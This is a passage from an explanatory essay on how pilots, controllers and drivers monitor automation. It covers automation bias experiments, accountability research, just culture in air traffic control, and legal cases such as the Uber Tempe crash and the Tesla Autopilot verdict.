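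Johnson concludes that automation changed the nature of the work without reducing its total, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The pilot performed about 30 percent fewer actions in the highly automated arrangement than in the mostly manual one. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two workloads were equal. The results also varied widely because the averages combine very different scenarios and styles of monitoring. The actions differed in length, and the gap looked smaller when Johnson added up the time they took.

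The mismatch counts also rest on the questionable assumption that the autoflight system is responsible for heading, vertical speed and airspeed because it is certified for those basic tasks. The tables therefore show only three mismatched functions in the highly automated arrangement, which are managing the vertical profile, managing the waypoints and communicating with controllers. But certification does not make a machine accountable, and Johnson says elsewhere that the person who delegates a job remains answerable for it. If the pilot also answers for heading, vertical speed and airspeed, the counts become 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order of the arrangements stays the same, but even the mostly manual one then has mismatches to monitor.

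The coherence figures depend on how the modeller divided the work into 21 functions, so they are useful for comparing arrangements within one model but not for comparing one model with another.

### Deciding when the pilot should look

Johnson's model is more realistic about when people check than the one-check rule. A pilot who plans ahead works out when the next check will be useful. For progress towards a waypoint, for example, the model divides the remaining distance by the aircraft's maximum speed to get the time until the next check. If the waypoint is ten nautical miles away and the maximum speed is 300 knots, the next check is due in two minutes. An aircraft flying at 250 knots will then have about 1.7 miles to go, so the following check is due 20 seconds later. The checks become more frequent as the waypoint gets closer.

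The model also includes two pilots who monitor less thoroughly than the planning pilot. One checks at regular intervals, and the other reacts only to immediate needs and checks little more than altitude and speed. In the tailwind scenario, the planning pilot checks the descent every 15 seconds, or every two seconds once the aircraft is more than 50 feet off its path. The second pilot checks every 60 seconds, and the reactive pilot skips all the monitoring that the mismatches require. The same allocation can therefore lead to very different amounts of monitoring, depending on how the pilot works.

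When the simulated pilot reached the limit on simultaneous actions, monitoring was usually dropped first, because Johnson had given most monitoring actions a lower priority than flying the aircraft or operating its automation. These priorities are a reasonable assumption about a busy pilot rather than a result of the simulation. The simulation does show what they could lead to, since the arrangements that depended most on monitoring lost a lot of it when the pilot had too much to do.

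### What perfect agents leave out

In the Schiphol study, the agents carried out every action immediately and without mistakes, and the responsible agent made every check the moment it was due. Landing times and spacing were therefore the same for every division of the work, so the study cannot show which division is safest.

Another limitation is that the monitoring actions record only that someone should have looked. They do not compare anything, find a fault or lead to an intervention. A simulation could log 65 checks by a controller whose display did not show the information needed for any of them. It also does not indicate whether a person would notice a fault during a check, which depends on the limits of attention and knowledge described earlier.

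Unusual events can look too easy for a similar reason. In Johnson's study, the pilot had no more to do on the disturbed flights than on the normal ones. The changed routes passed fewer waypoints, which removed some actions. The model also left out some of the things a pilot might do in response, and an omitted action adds nothing to the calculated taskload, however demanding it would be in practice.

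If a perfect agent, which never hesitates or forgets, still has too much to do, a real controller will not cope either, and better training will not solve the problem. A manageable taskload is much weaker evidence that a real controller will cope, because real people are slower and make mistakes. When the taskload is too high, the designer should try a realistic schedule of checks before accepting the result, because the one-check rule may demand more monitoring than safety requires, as it did in the invented arrival.

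Bhattacharyya recommends that designers specify how someone will monitor each action, how often, and where the information will come from. The simulation could then count those checks and give each a realistic duration. He also suggests modelling people's tendency to delay or forget actions when they are busy, and what they should do when something goes wrong.

Johnson's standard for validating the measures was whether they captured known problems with dividing work between pilots and automation. Meeting that standard would show that the model agrees with what experts already believe about existing cockpits, but not that a pilot in a new one will take 543 actions, or that 543 is too many. To test those predictions, researchers would have to count what people do in a simulator or on real flights and compare the counts with the model's.

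Trials with pilots and controllers are expensive, so researchers can test only a few situations. The simulation can help them choose which ones. If the model predicts a burst of monitoring 480 seconds into an arrival, they can start a trial shortly before that point, introduce a fault during the burst and see whether the controller catches it.

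## Whether being held accountable makes people monitor better

The simulated agents at Schiphol made every check the moment it was due. A real controller, however, can be accountable for an interval and still not look at it. Controllers ought to look because they are accountable, but that doesn't show that accountability makes people look more often or catch more errors. To test whether it does, researchers have to give people the same task with the same faults and make only some of them expect to explain what they did.

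### Checking too little and following wrong advice

Automation complacency means checking a machine too little. A controller who stops looking at the intervals because the spacing tool has always been right is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It produces commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice although better evidence contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out.

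In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave the first full account of how complacency and automation bias are related, and traced both largely to attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and gave less attention to the automated one. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

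Later work has qualified this account. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a decision aid that worked perfectly, then gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. One likely reason is that people can see when advice is missing, while wrong advice looks like the correct advice they have been receiving.

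The conclusion about instructions now looks too strong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which warnings reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI system. Linda Skitka's research group earlier found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Researchers still disagree about why people follow wrong advice from machines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two explanations, that people use the machine as a mental shortcut and that they trust it too much. If people copy the machine to save effort, accountability may lead them to start checking its advice because a supervisor is going to ask about it. It gives them less reason to change if they sincerely believe that the machine has better judgment, since they can honestly defend the decision on those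 grounds.

### One hundred events in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simple flight task that her group used to study these errors. Each of 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. The flights included 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and the student had to press the right button for each.

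Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one never followed it.

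Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid is therefore a good choice if every event matters equally, but a bad one if a mistake on any of those 12 could cause an accident.

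The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent.

In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used the same kind of task to test the effect of accountability. One group of students was not accountable. The other four groups each expected to justify one aspect of their work: their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses, or their tracking of the target.

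Holding students accountable for overall performance or for accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors, but holding them accountable for speed or tracking did not. The drop in omission errors implies that they checked the gauges and the map better, because those were the only way to learn of an event when the aid was silent.

This pattern fits the students' interests. Checking the gauges does not improve the tracking score, and the quickest way to respond to advice is to follow it. People monitored better when they were accountable for something that monitoring improved. The same could happen in a control centre, where a controller whose manager reviews only the landing rate has a reason to accept every speed from the spacing tool without checking it.

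### Knowing beforehand, and not knowing what the audience wants

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on a much wider range of judgments, mostly made without automation. Accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made bias worse. People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically if, before forming an opinion, they learned that they would have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, wanted accuracy, and cared more about how people reached a decision than which decision they reached.

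The timing of the announcement matters because people who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it. If a supervisor tells a controller at the start of a shift that they will review some of the day's decisions together, the controller has a reason to check which aircraft the spacing tool is tracking before accepting a speed of 210 knots. Announcing the review afterwards gives the controller a reason to look for arguments in favour of 210.

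Whether people know their audience's views matters because, as Tetlock assumes in *Accountability*, people generally want to keep the respect of those who judge them. A controller who knows that the manager dislikes delays can prepare an acceptable answer without examining the traffic more closely.

*Do the Right Thing* put professionals from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Employees usually know what their managers want, so it is hard to hold them accountable without their knowing which answer would be acceptable.

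Looking at how people monitor also has a practical advantage when failures are rare. Suppose a spacing tool issues one wrong speed in every 1,000, and a controller receives 300 speeds in a month. In about three months out of four, none of the 300 will be wrong. In those months, a manager who looks only at outcomes will see no difference between a controller who checks every speed and one who checks none. Asking both controllers how they check would reveal the difference, if they answer truthfully.

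The law makes pilots and controllers accountable for outcomes, but employers can still ask about the process. A supervisor who asks "How did you know the tool was following the right aircraft?" gives the controller a reason to check next time.

### Pilots who already felt accountable

The result for students did not carry over to airline pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which the automation failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

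Being held accountable by an experimenter may have added little because the pilots were already accountable to an airline and a regulator. Conscientious pilots may also both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making a less conscientious pilot accountable might not help. The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking more only when they looked back through their data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison.

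People can be formally accountable for a task without feeling responsible for it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes how people feel less responsible for a task they share, even when they share it with an automatic system. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that a decision aid can erode accountability if it weakens the user's sense of responsibility. Adding a second person does not necessarily help either. Skitka's group found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to make both kinds of error.

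Two later studies tested accountability with students and games. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. That is encouraging, because a poor aid needs the most checking. However, people using an aid that is wrong 40 percent of the time get far more reminders to check than people using an autopilot.

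Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested whether accountability works when no researcher is in the room. Forty people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared, their own scores and the partner's score, but not in the combined score, how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, or any of six workload ratings.

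This is weak evidence that accountability improves monitoring. The combined score, which is the best measure of how well the person and the machine did together, showed no clear benefit. The two groups also differed in more than accountability, because only one believed that the game was being recorded. Testing 11 unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent threshold gives a 43 percent chance of at least one false positive. Wilkins's measures were related, so that figure is only a rough guide, but it is a reason not to rely on a few significant results.

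### Recent experiments with AI advice

The closest recent experiments changed what people stood to gain or lose from a decision, instead of asking them to justify it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), online workers judged whether reviews were fake, with advice from an AI system. The researchers put some workers under more pressure by making them feel they could lose a bonus. Those workers used the advice more appropriately and were better at rejecting it when it was wrong. Adding an explanation from the AI system did not change this.

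*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces overreliance on AI partly to how people are rewarded for the task. In its experiment, several incentive schemes significantly reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI.

Ordinary rewards can discourage checking. Suppose an AI system is right 90 percent of the time, a careful check raises that to 95 percent, and a worker earns one dollar for each correct answer. Checking then earns the worker an extra five cents per case on average. If the time it takes is worth ten cents to the worker, copying the AI makes more sense. If a wrong answer also costs the worker two dollars, checking is worth 15 cents on average, which is more than the value of the time.

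Accountability could work in the same way, by attaching worse consequences to an unnoticed error. But a bonus depends only on the answer, whereas an audience's judgment can also depend on its preferences and on how persuasive the explanation is. These two experiments therefore do not prove that a duty to explain improves monitoring.

Accountability may also make people rely too little on a good machine. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite research in which people penalise algorithms more than humans for the same imperfections. They argue that more accountable people examine information more critically, so they may hold an algorithm's errors against it even when its accuracy is high. A manager could then reject advice that is right 95 percent of the time because of its errors, even if the manager's own judgment is worse.

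A more direct test, the registered experiment *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027. Participants forecast demand for a product, with or without an AI tool. The experiment separately varies how much reason they have to trust the tool and whether they are accountable for its errors.

### Defensive intervention and checks for the record

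Hall (2015) reviews research on accountability at work and lists harmful effects, including wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping. For monitoring, one likely harm is defensive intervention, in which the responsible person steps in mainly to avoid criticism.

In the earlier example, a needless intervention did 1 unit of harm and a late one did 99, so the supervisor should step in whenever the chance of failure was above 1 percent. Now suppose the supervisor expects the organisation to punish a late intervention ten times as severely, as if it had done 990 units of harm. To protect themselves, the supervisor would step in whenever the chance of failure was above about 0.1 percent. Just above that threshold, about 990 out of 991 interventions will be unnecessary.

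If the organisation instead treats every delay as ten times worse than it is, the threshold for stepping in rises to about 9 percent, and the supervisor will leave alone many situations that justify intervention. In both cases the supervisor responds sensibly to the accountability they face, but either the aircraft are less well protected or the airport handles fewer of them.

Accountability can also produce records of checks that nobody made. Suppose a controller has to tick a box for each of 60 speeds to confirm that they checked it. Checking them all properly takes 15 minutes, at 15 seconds each, while ticking the boxes without checking takes about one minute. The manager sees the same 60 ticks either way, so a busy controller can satisfy the manager without finding any errors.

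Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes how time pressure and targets can turn human review of AI output into routine acceptance. Requiring more signatures would make this worse, because each signature takes time away from checking. Planting errors in a simulator session and counting how many the person finds would test monitoring better than signatures do.

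People who expect punishment may also keep quiet about their mistakes. Suppose a controller notices at the last moment that the tool has been tracking the wrong aircraft, and corrects the spacing before anyone else notices. A report would help the provider fix the display, but it would also show that the controller had missed the error for several minutes. If the controller says nothing, the next controller will have to use the same unfixed display.

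### Just culture in air traffic control

Just culture is aviation's main attempt to keep people accountable without losing these reports. A 2014 European regulation defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions that match their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The regulation requires controllers, pilots and others to report specified safety occurrences, normally within 72 hours. It forbids employers to penalise people for what they report, with exceptions for serious misconduct.

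Just culture therefore separates explanations from penalties, which accountability usually combines. The controller still has to explain what happened, but an honest mistake should not lead to a penalty. This meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, because the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask and is interested in how the mistake came about.

The best-known example is Denmark, where air traffic controllers had good reason to fear punishment for reporting mistakes until a change in the law in 2001 gave them confidentiality and protection. Naviair, the Danish air traffic company, says it received nearly 1,000 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with about 15 the year before.

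Controllers can hardly have started making over 60 times as many mistakes, so most of the increase must have come from events they would not have reported before. The figures measure willingness to report and do not show that anyone monitored better. Any improvement in monitoring would have to come later, from changes the company made after reading the reports.

The main criticism of just culture concerns the line between an honest mistake and gross negligence. Sidney Dekker argues that no definition can settle where this line falls, so the important question is who draws it. Suppose two controllers each overlook the same error for four minutes. The first controller's aircraft stay well apart, while the second's nearly collide. Both controllers did the same thing, but the second is much more likely to look negligent to someone who knows the result.

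The person who decides whether an error was negligent may also have an interest in the outcome. If a manager leaves one controller to do the work of two, as managers at Zurich had long tolerated before the Überlingen collision, a finding that the controller was negligent draws attention away from the staffing. A review panel that includes working controllers and people from outside the company would reduce this problem. Controllers would still have some fear of punishment, because prosecutors are not bound by an employer's promise.

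### An hour in the laboratory and years on the job

Skitka's eight flights lasted about 67 minutes in total, and the aid failed 12 times, about once every five and a half minutes. A controller may see failures far less often. If a spacing tool gives one wrong speed in 10,000 and a controller receives 200 speeds per shift, the controller will get a wrong one about once every 50 shifts. The students in the study also expected to explain their results within the hour, while a controller may go for months without anyone asking about a particular check.

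The effect of accountability could easily fade over that time, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long it lasts. Reliance on the machine may also grow. According to Tech Policy Press, people who used AI systems that gave direct answers came to rely on them more, which made them worse at spotting even obvious errors later.

Controllers and pilots also know much more about the task than a student does after two practice trials, and a mistake could kill people and end their careers. They may already care enough without the prospect of an interview. That would fit the results for the airline pilots, and it would mean that reminding professionals they are accountable helps an employer less than the student experiments suggest.

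Motivation also cannot supply missing information. In Skitka's task, every aid failure was visible on a gauge or a map that the students knew to be accurate, so a student motivated by accountability to look could find it. A controller whose display does not show which aircraft the tool is tracking cannot find that error by trying harder. Accountability will not keep a person's attention from fading on a long, quiet shift either.

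An air traffic control provider could test accountability under more realistic conditions. It could tell a randomly chosen group of controllers that a supervisor would regularly ask how they had checked their automation, and change nothing for the rest. Several months later, both groups could work a full shift in a simulator with one or two planted faults. The researchers would need to count missed faults and needless interventions, and compare how many errors each group had reported during those months.

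## What happens when the accountable person cannot monitor well enough

Pritchett proposes two tests of a duty to monitor: whether the person could recognise that the automation was failing, and whether they could still recover in time. The duty fails the first test if a controller's display does not show which aircraft a spacing tool is tracking, because the controller cannot recognise a failure until the interval starts to shrink. It fails the second if a supervisor needs 75 seconds to deal with a failure that causes harm in 60.

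Both tests are about what an attentive person could do in principle. A job can pass them at every moment of a shift and still be too hard to do for the whole shift. A safety driver on an empty road may be able to see a pedestrian and brake in time at any given second, but attention to a quiet scene fades within half an hour. Assessing the job fairly therefore also means considering how long the person must keep watching.

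Pritchett objects to the usual explanation for failed monitoring, that the person was complacent, because it treats poor vigilance almost as a moral failing. She also points out the contradiction in promoting automation as a way to eliminate human error, then calling it human error when the automation fails and nobody disconnects it.

### Whether an impossible duty still binds

A principle in philosophy, usually associated with Immanuel Kant, is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If a controller had no way of knowing that the tool was tracking the wrong aircraft, it makes no sense to say they ought to have noticed.

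The opposing view is that accountability comes with the role. Captains and controllers accept the job knowing that they will answer for outcomes they cannot fully control, and passengers rely on someone to do so. If people could escape accountability by showing that a failure was hard to see, they would have less reason to prepare for it. The law also sometimes holds people liable when they are not at fault. For example, an employer often has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work.

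These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the duty to catch a particular failure and the second mostly concerns who must explain it or bear the consequences afterwards. A controller can reasonably owe an explanation for a collision they could not have prevented, but punishing them for it is much harder to justify.

Accepting a role is a weaker reason to hold someone accountable if they did not know what the role involved or could not refuse it. Before the first 737 MAX crash, pilots did not know that MCAS existed, so they could not have agreed to monitor it.

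Sometimes a person is responsible for being unable to monitor. A driver who looks down for a phone cannot see the road, but could have kept watching it. Similarly, a controller who knows that the display does not show the tracked aircraft cannot see on the screen that a crew is following the wrong one, but can report the problem, ask each crew which aircraft it is following, or refuse to use the procedure. The controller has no duty to catch an error the screen does not show, but is still obliged to take such steps beforehand. If the controller reports the problem and the employer changes nothing, most of the fault for the next unnoticed error lies with the employer.

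### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside in a crash. It can happen without anyone intending it. Elish writes mainly about how the American public and press perceive blame, not about legal liability.

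One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer how much water there was from a tank that stayed full, and they concluded there was too much and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter that set off the accident.

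The operators failed the first test because their instruments gave misleading readings, so the case fits Elish's idea well. But although they lacked information, they did have control, and they used it to switch off equipment that would have helped.

Her other main example, Air France Flight 447, fits less well. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus over the Atlantic, and the flight computers handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

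Elish writes that the crew should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so on paper they passed both tests. She argues that the system had prepared them badly. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automation, and the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the correct action.

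French investigators listed the crew's responses, the crew's training and the system's feedback among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also gives a counterexample to the idea that blame simply falls on the nearest person with little control. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician rapidly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician delivered another. Blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who could detect the failure only from patients' reports of pain.

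She suggests two reasons for the difference. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault. The machine had also clearly failed to work as designed, while the automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 largely did what it was designed to do.

These cases support a narrower claim than the metaphor implies, which is that an operator is most likely to be blamed when the news breaks before the investigation, the machine has no obvious defect, and the operator has visibly done something wrong. The cases cannot show how often this happens, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. A better test would compare the first week's news coverage with the final investigation reports for a large sample of accidents.

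Certification can contribute to the pattern. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails to recover, the autopilot is not at fault under the certification standard, and only the pilot is left to blame.

### Controllers and managers on trial

In 1976 a British Airways Trident and a Yugoslav DC-9 collided near Zagreb, killing all 176 people on board. The controller, Gradimir Tasić, was working a busy sector alone because his colleague had gone to look for a replacement who was late. He told the DC-9 crew to stop climbing because another aircraft was crossing ahead at 33,500 feet. But the Trident was at 33,000 feet, and the DC-9 levelled off at that height.

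A court convicted Tasić and acquitted the other air traffic staff on trial with him. He served a little over two years of a seven-year prison sentence and was released after a campaign by other controllers. The case comes close to a moral crumple zone, because he was working from a wrong altitude, with very little time and no colleague beside him.

A Swiss court convicted four managers of the air navigation company in 2007 over the Überlingen collision and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. The controller on duty could not stand trial because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision had killed him in 2004. The court placed criminal responsibility on people who had influenced how well the controller could monitor, rather than only on whoever was at the screen.

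### The safety driver in Tempe

After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. According to Elish, federal investigators found in a preliminary report two months later that Uber's system had failed to recognise the pedestrian and had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking.

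In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, but they also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little to address their complacency. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence than the original charge of negligent homicide, and received three years of supervised probation.

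The driver had no control over the software, but she could see the road and brake, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. The job therefore seems to have passed both of Pritchett's tests just before the crash. This does not show that anyone could have done it reliably for hours at a time, a problem Uber was better placed than the driver to address.

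### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He was pressing the accelerator, which had taken the car to 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a T-junction into a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. The impact killed her and seriously injured him.

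McGee accepted that watching the road was his job. A pretrial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), records his admission that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. Covering that distance at 62 miles per hour takes about 11 seconds, so he had the information and the time to stop.

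Other facts in the ruling concern Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but did not sound an alert or apply the emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on this road.

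In three months of ownership, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. Tesla had a record of this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

The judge let the main claims go to trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, puts the award at $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

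The judge refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it (The Daily Record, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). In November 2026 Tesla was still asking a federal appeals court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

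An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The plaintiff in that case was a driver who had been drinking, whereas the Florida case was the first with a third-party victim, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This difference matters for the argument about accepting a role, because a driver who switches on Autopilot may have agreed to watch it, while a person standing at the roadside has not agreed to anything.

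The Florida jury held both the driver and the company accountable. It assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, who could have prevented the crash, and a third to the company, which knew he was not watching. This was one jury's decision, and the appeals court may still overturn it.

### Giving the work back

When a person cannot monitor automation well enough, the simplest remedy is to let them do the work themselves. If the controller assigns every speed, the same person acts and is accountable, and there is no tool to check.

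Giving the work back to the controller takes up the controller's time. Suppose eight aircraft each need a new speed every two minutes, and the controller takes ten seconds to work out and issue each one. That takes 80 seconds of every two minutes. Checking every speed properly, at 15 seconds each, would take the full two minutes, while glancing at the eight intervals would take 16 seconds. Giving the work back therefore makes sense if the automation needs thorough checking, but it takes the controller much more time if a glance would be enough.

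Giving the automation's work back to a person can also make the operation less safe. Elish criticises how people assign blame for automation failures, but accepts that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall. A pilot could not do the computer's work for some functions, such as fly-by-wire.

### Making someone else answer

Lawmakers can instead leave the machine in control and make its maker or operator accountable. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for some driving. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel that way safely and legally.

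Each authorised vehicle has a company, such as its manufacturer or software developer, that is accountable for how it drives. The person who would otherwise be the driver is the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, that person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from the driving, such as speeding, but still has to deal with matters such as insurance. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the vehicle.

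A car with driver assistance that the driver must monitor, like McGee's, would not qualify as self-driving under the Act, so its driver would remain accountable.

A difficulty also remains when the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, because the immunity ends after a set period. Whoever sets that period has to apply Pritchett's second test. If the period is ten seconds, a driver who needs 25 becomes accountable for a car they do not yet control. The scheme has little practical record so far. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

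Making companies liable may discourage them from developing useful products. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce made this argument against the Florida verdict (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which has an interest in the answer just as the business groups do, replied that liability gives companies a reason to make products safer (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

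A maker's financial reason to prevent harm depends on how much of that harm it must pay for. Suppose a better driver-monitoring system costs $50 per car and prevents an average of $80 in harm. A maker that pays for all the harm saves $30 per car by installing it. A maker that pays for a third avoids only about $27 in payments, so it has no financial reason to install the system unless punitive damages or regulators give it one. But if makers also had to pay for harm that their products could not reasonably prevent, they might withdraw products that save lives.

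### Buying time and information

The third remedy keeps the person accountable and makes the job possible. In the spacing example, an airliner flying at 210 knots is closing on a leader flying at 190, and the two must stay at least 2.5 nautical miles apart. If they start 60 seconds apart, or about 3.17 miles, the controller has two minutes before they are too close. Starting them 75 seconds apart gives the controller almost four and a half minutes.

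Those 15 seconds more than double the time available, but they reduce the number of aircraft the runway can receive from 60 an hour to 48. An airport may decide not to use the tool if protecting against a rare error means losing a fifth of its arrivals.

Giving the person better information is often cheaper, particularly when the machine already has it. McGee's car had detected the obstacles, so a sound could have prompted him to look up. Showing the controller which aircraft the tool is tracking would also solve the problem on the first test without widening any intervals. The provider would have to pay for the data link and the display, and controllers would have one more thing to read. But information doesn't help if the person has too little time to use it or has stopped paying attention.

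### Reliable enough to leave alone

A designer can also try to make a function so reliable that nobody needs to watch it, as engineers have done with engine controllers. How much safer the machine has to become depends on how good the human monitor was.

Suppose a spacing tool makes a dangerous error in one arrival out of 10,000. If a controller catches nine out of ten of these errors, one arrival in 100,000 goes wrong, and the tool would have to become ten times as reliable to match that without a controller. If the controller catches only one error in ten, because the display hides most of them, nine arrivals in 100,000 go wrong, compared with ten if nobody were monitoring. The controller then adds very little safety but could still be blamed for all nine.

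Proving high reliability takes a long time. To be 95 percent confident that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 arrivals, engineers would need to observe about 300,000 arrivals without one. At 500 arrivals a day, that would take 600 days, and a change to the software or the traffic could make some of the evidence obsolete.

According to Elish, Google's self-driving car programme switched to this route after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing difficult situations back to a driver. A similar principle would keep people fully involved in a function until a machine can do it without them. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij (2025) warns that following this principle strictly would hold back more advanced automation in air traffic control for decades.

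### Whole flights for the machine

De Rooij studied a compromise in which the automation handles some flights completely and the controller handles the rest. The Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and part of Germany, is developing such a system, which would handle simple flights and leave complex ones to people.

In the first experiment, six professional controllers from Maastricht each worked a 95-minute simulation with 104 flights. They could give any flight to the automation or take it back at any time. The automation resolved conflicts between its own flights by changing their altitudes, but the controllers had to resolve conflicts between its flights and theirs. The simulator suggested which flights to delegate, but the controllers mostly ignored the suggestions. Most also rejected the idea of giving the automation one part of the airspace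 and keeping the rest.

This arrangement is weakest when a delegated flight conflicts with a manual one. If a controller keeps 8 of 20 flights and delegates 12, then 96 of the 190 possible pairs include one of each. Few of those pairs will ever come into conflict, but because there are so many, it matters which flights are grouped together.

In a later experiment, controllers rated the complexity of individual flights placed in snapshots of real traffic. Their ratings differed, but the controllers reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights. Much of the complexity seemed to come from possible interactions with other aircraft.

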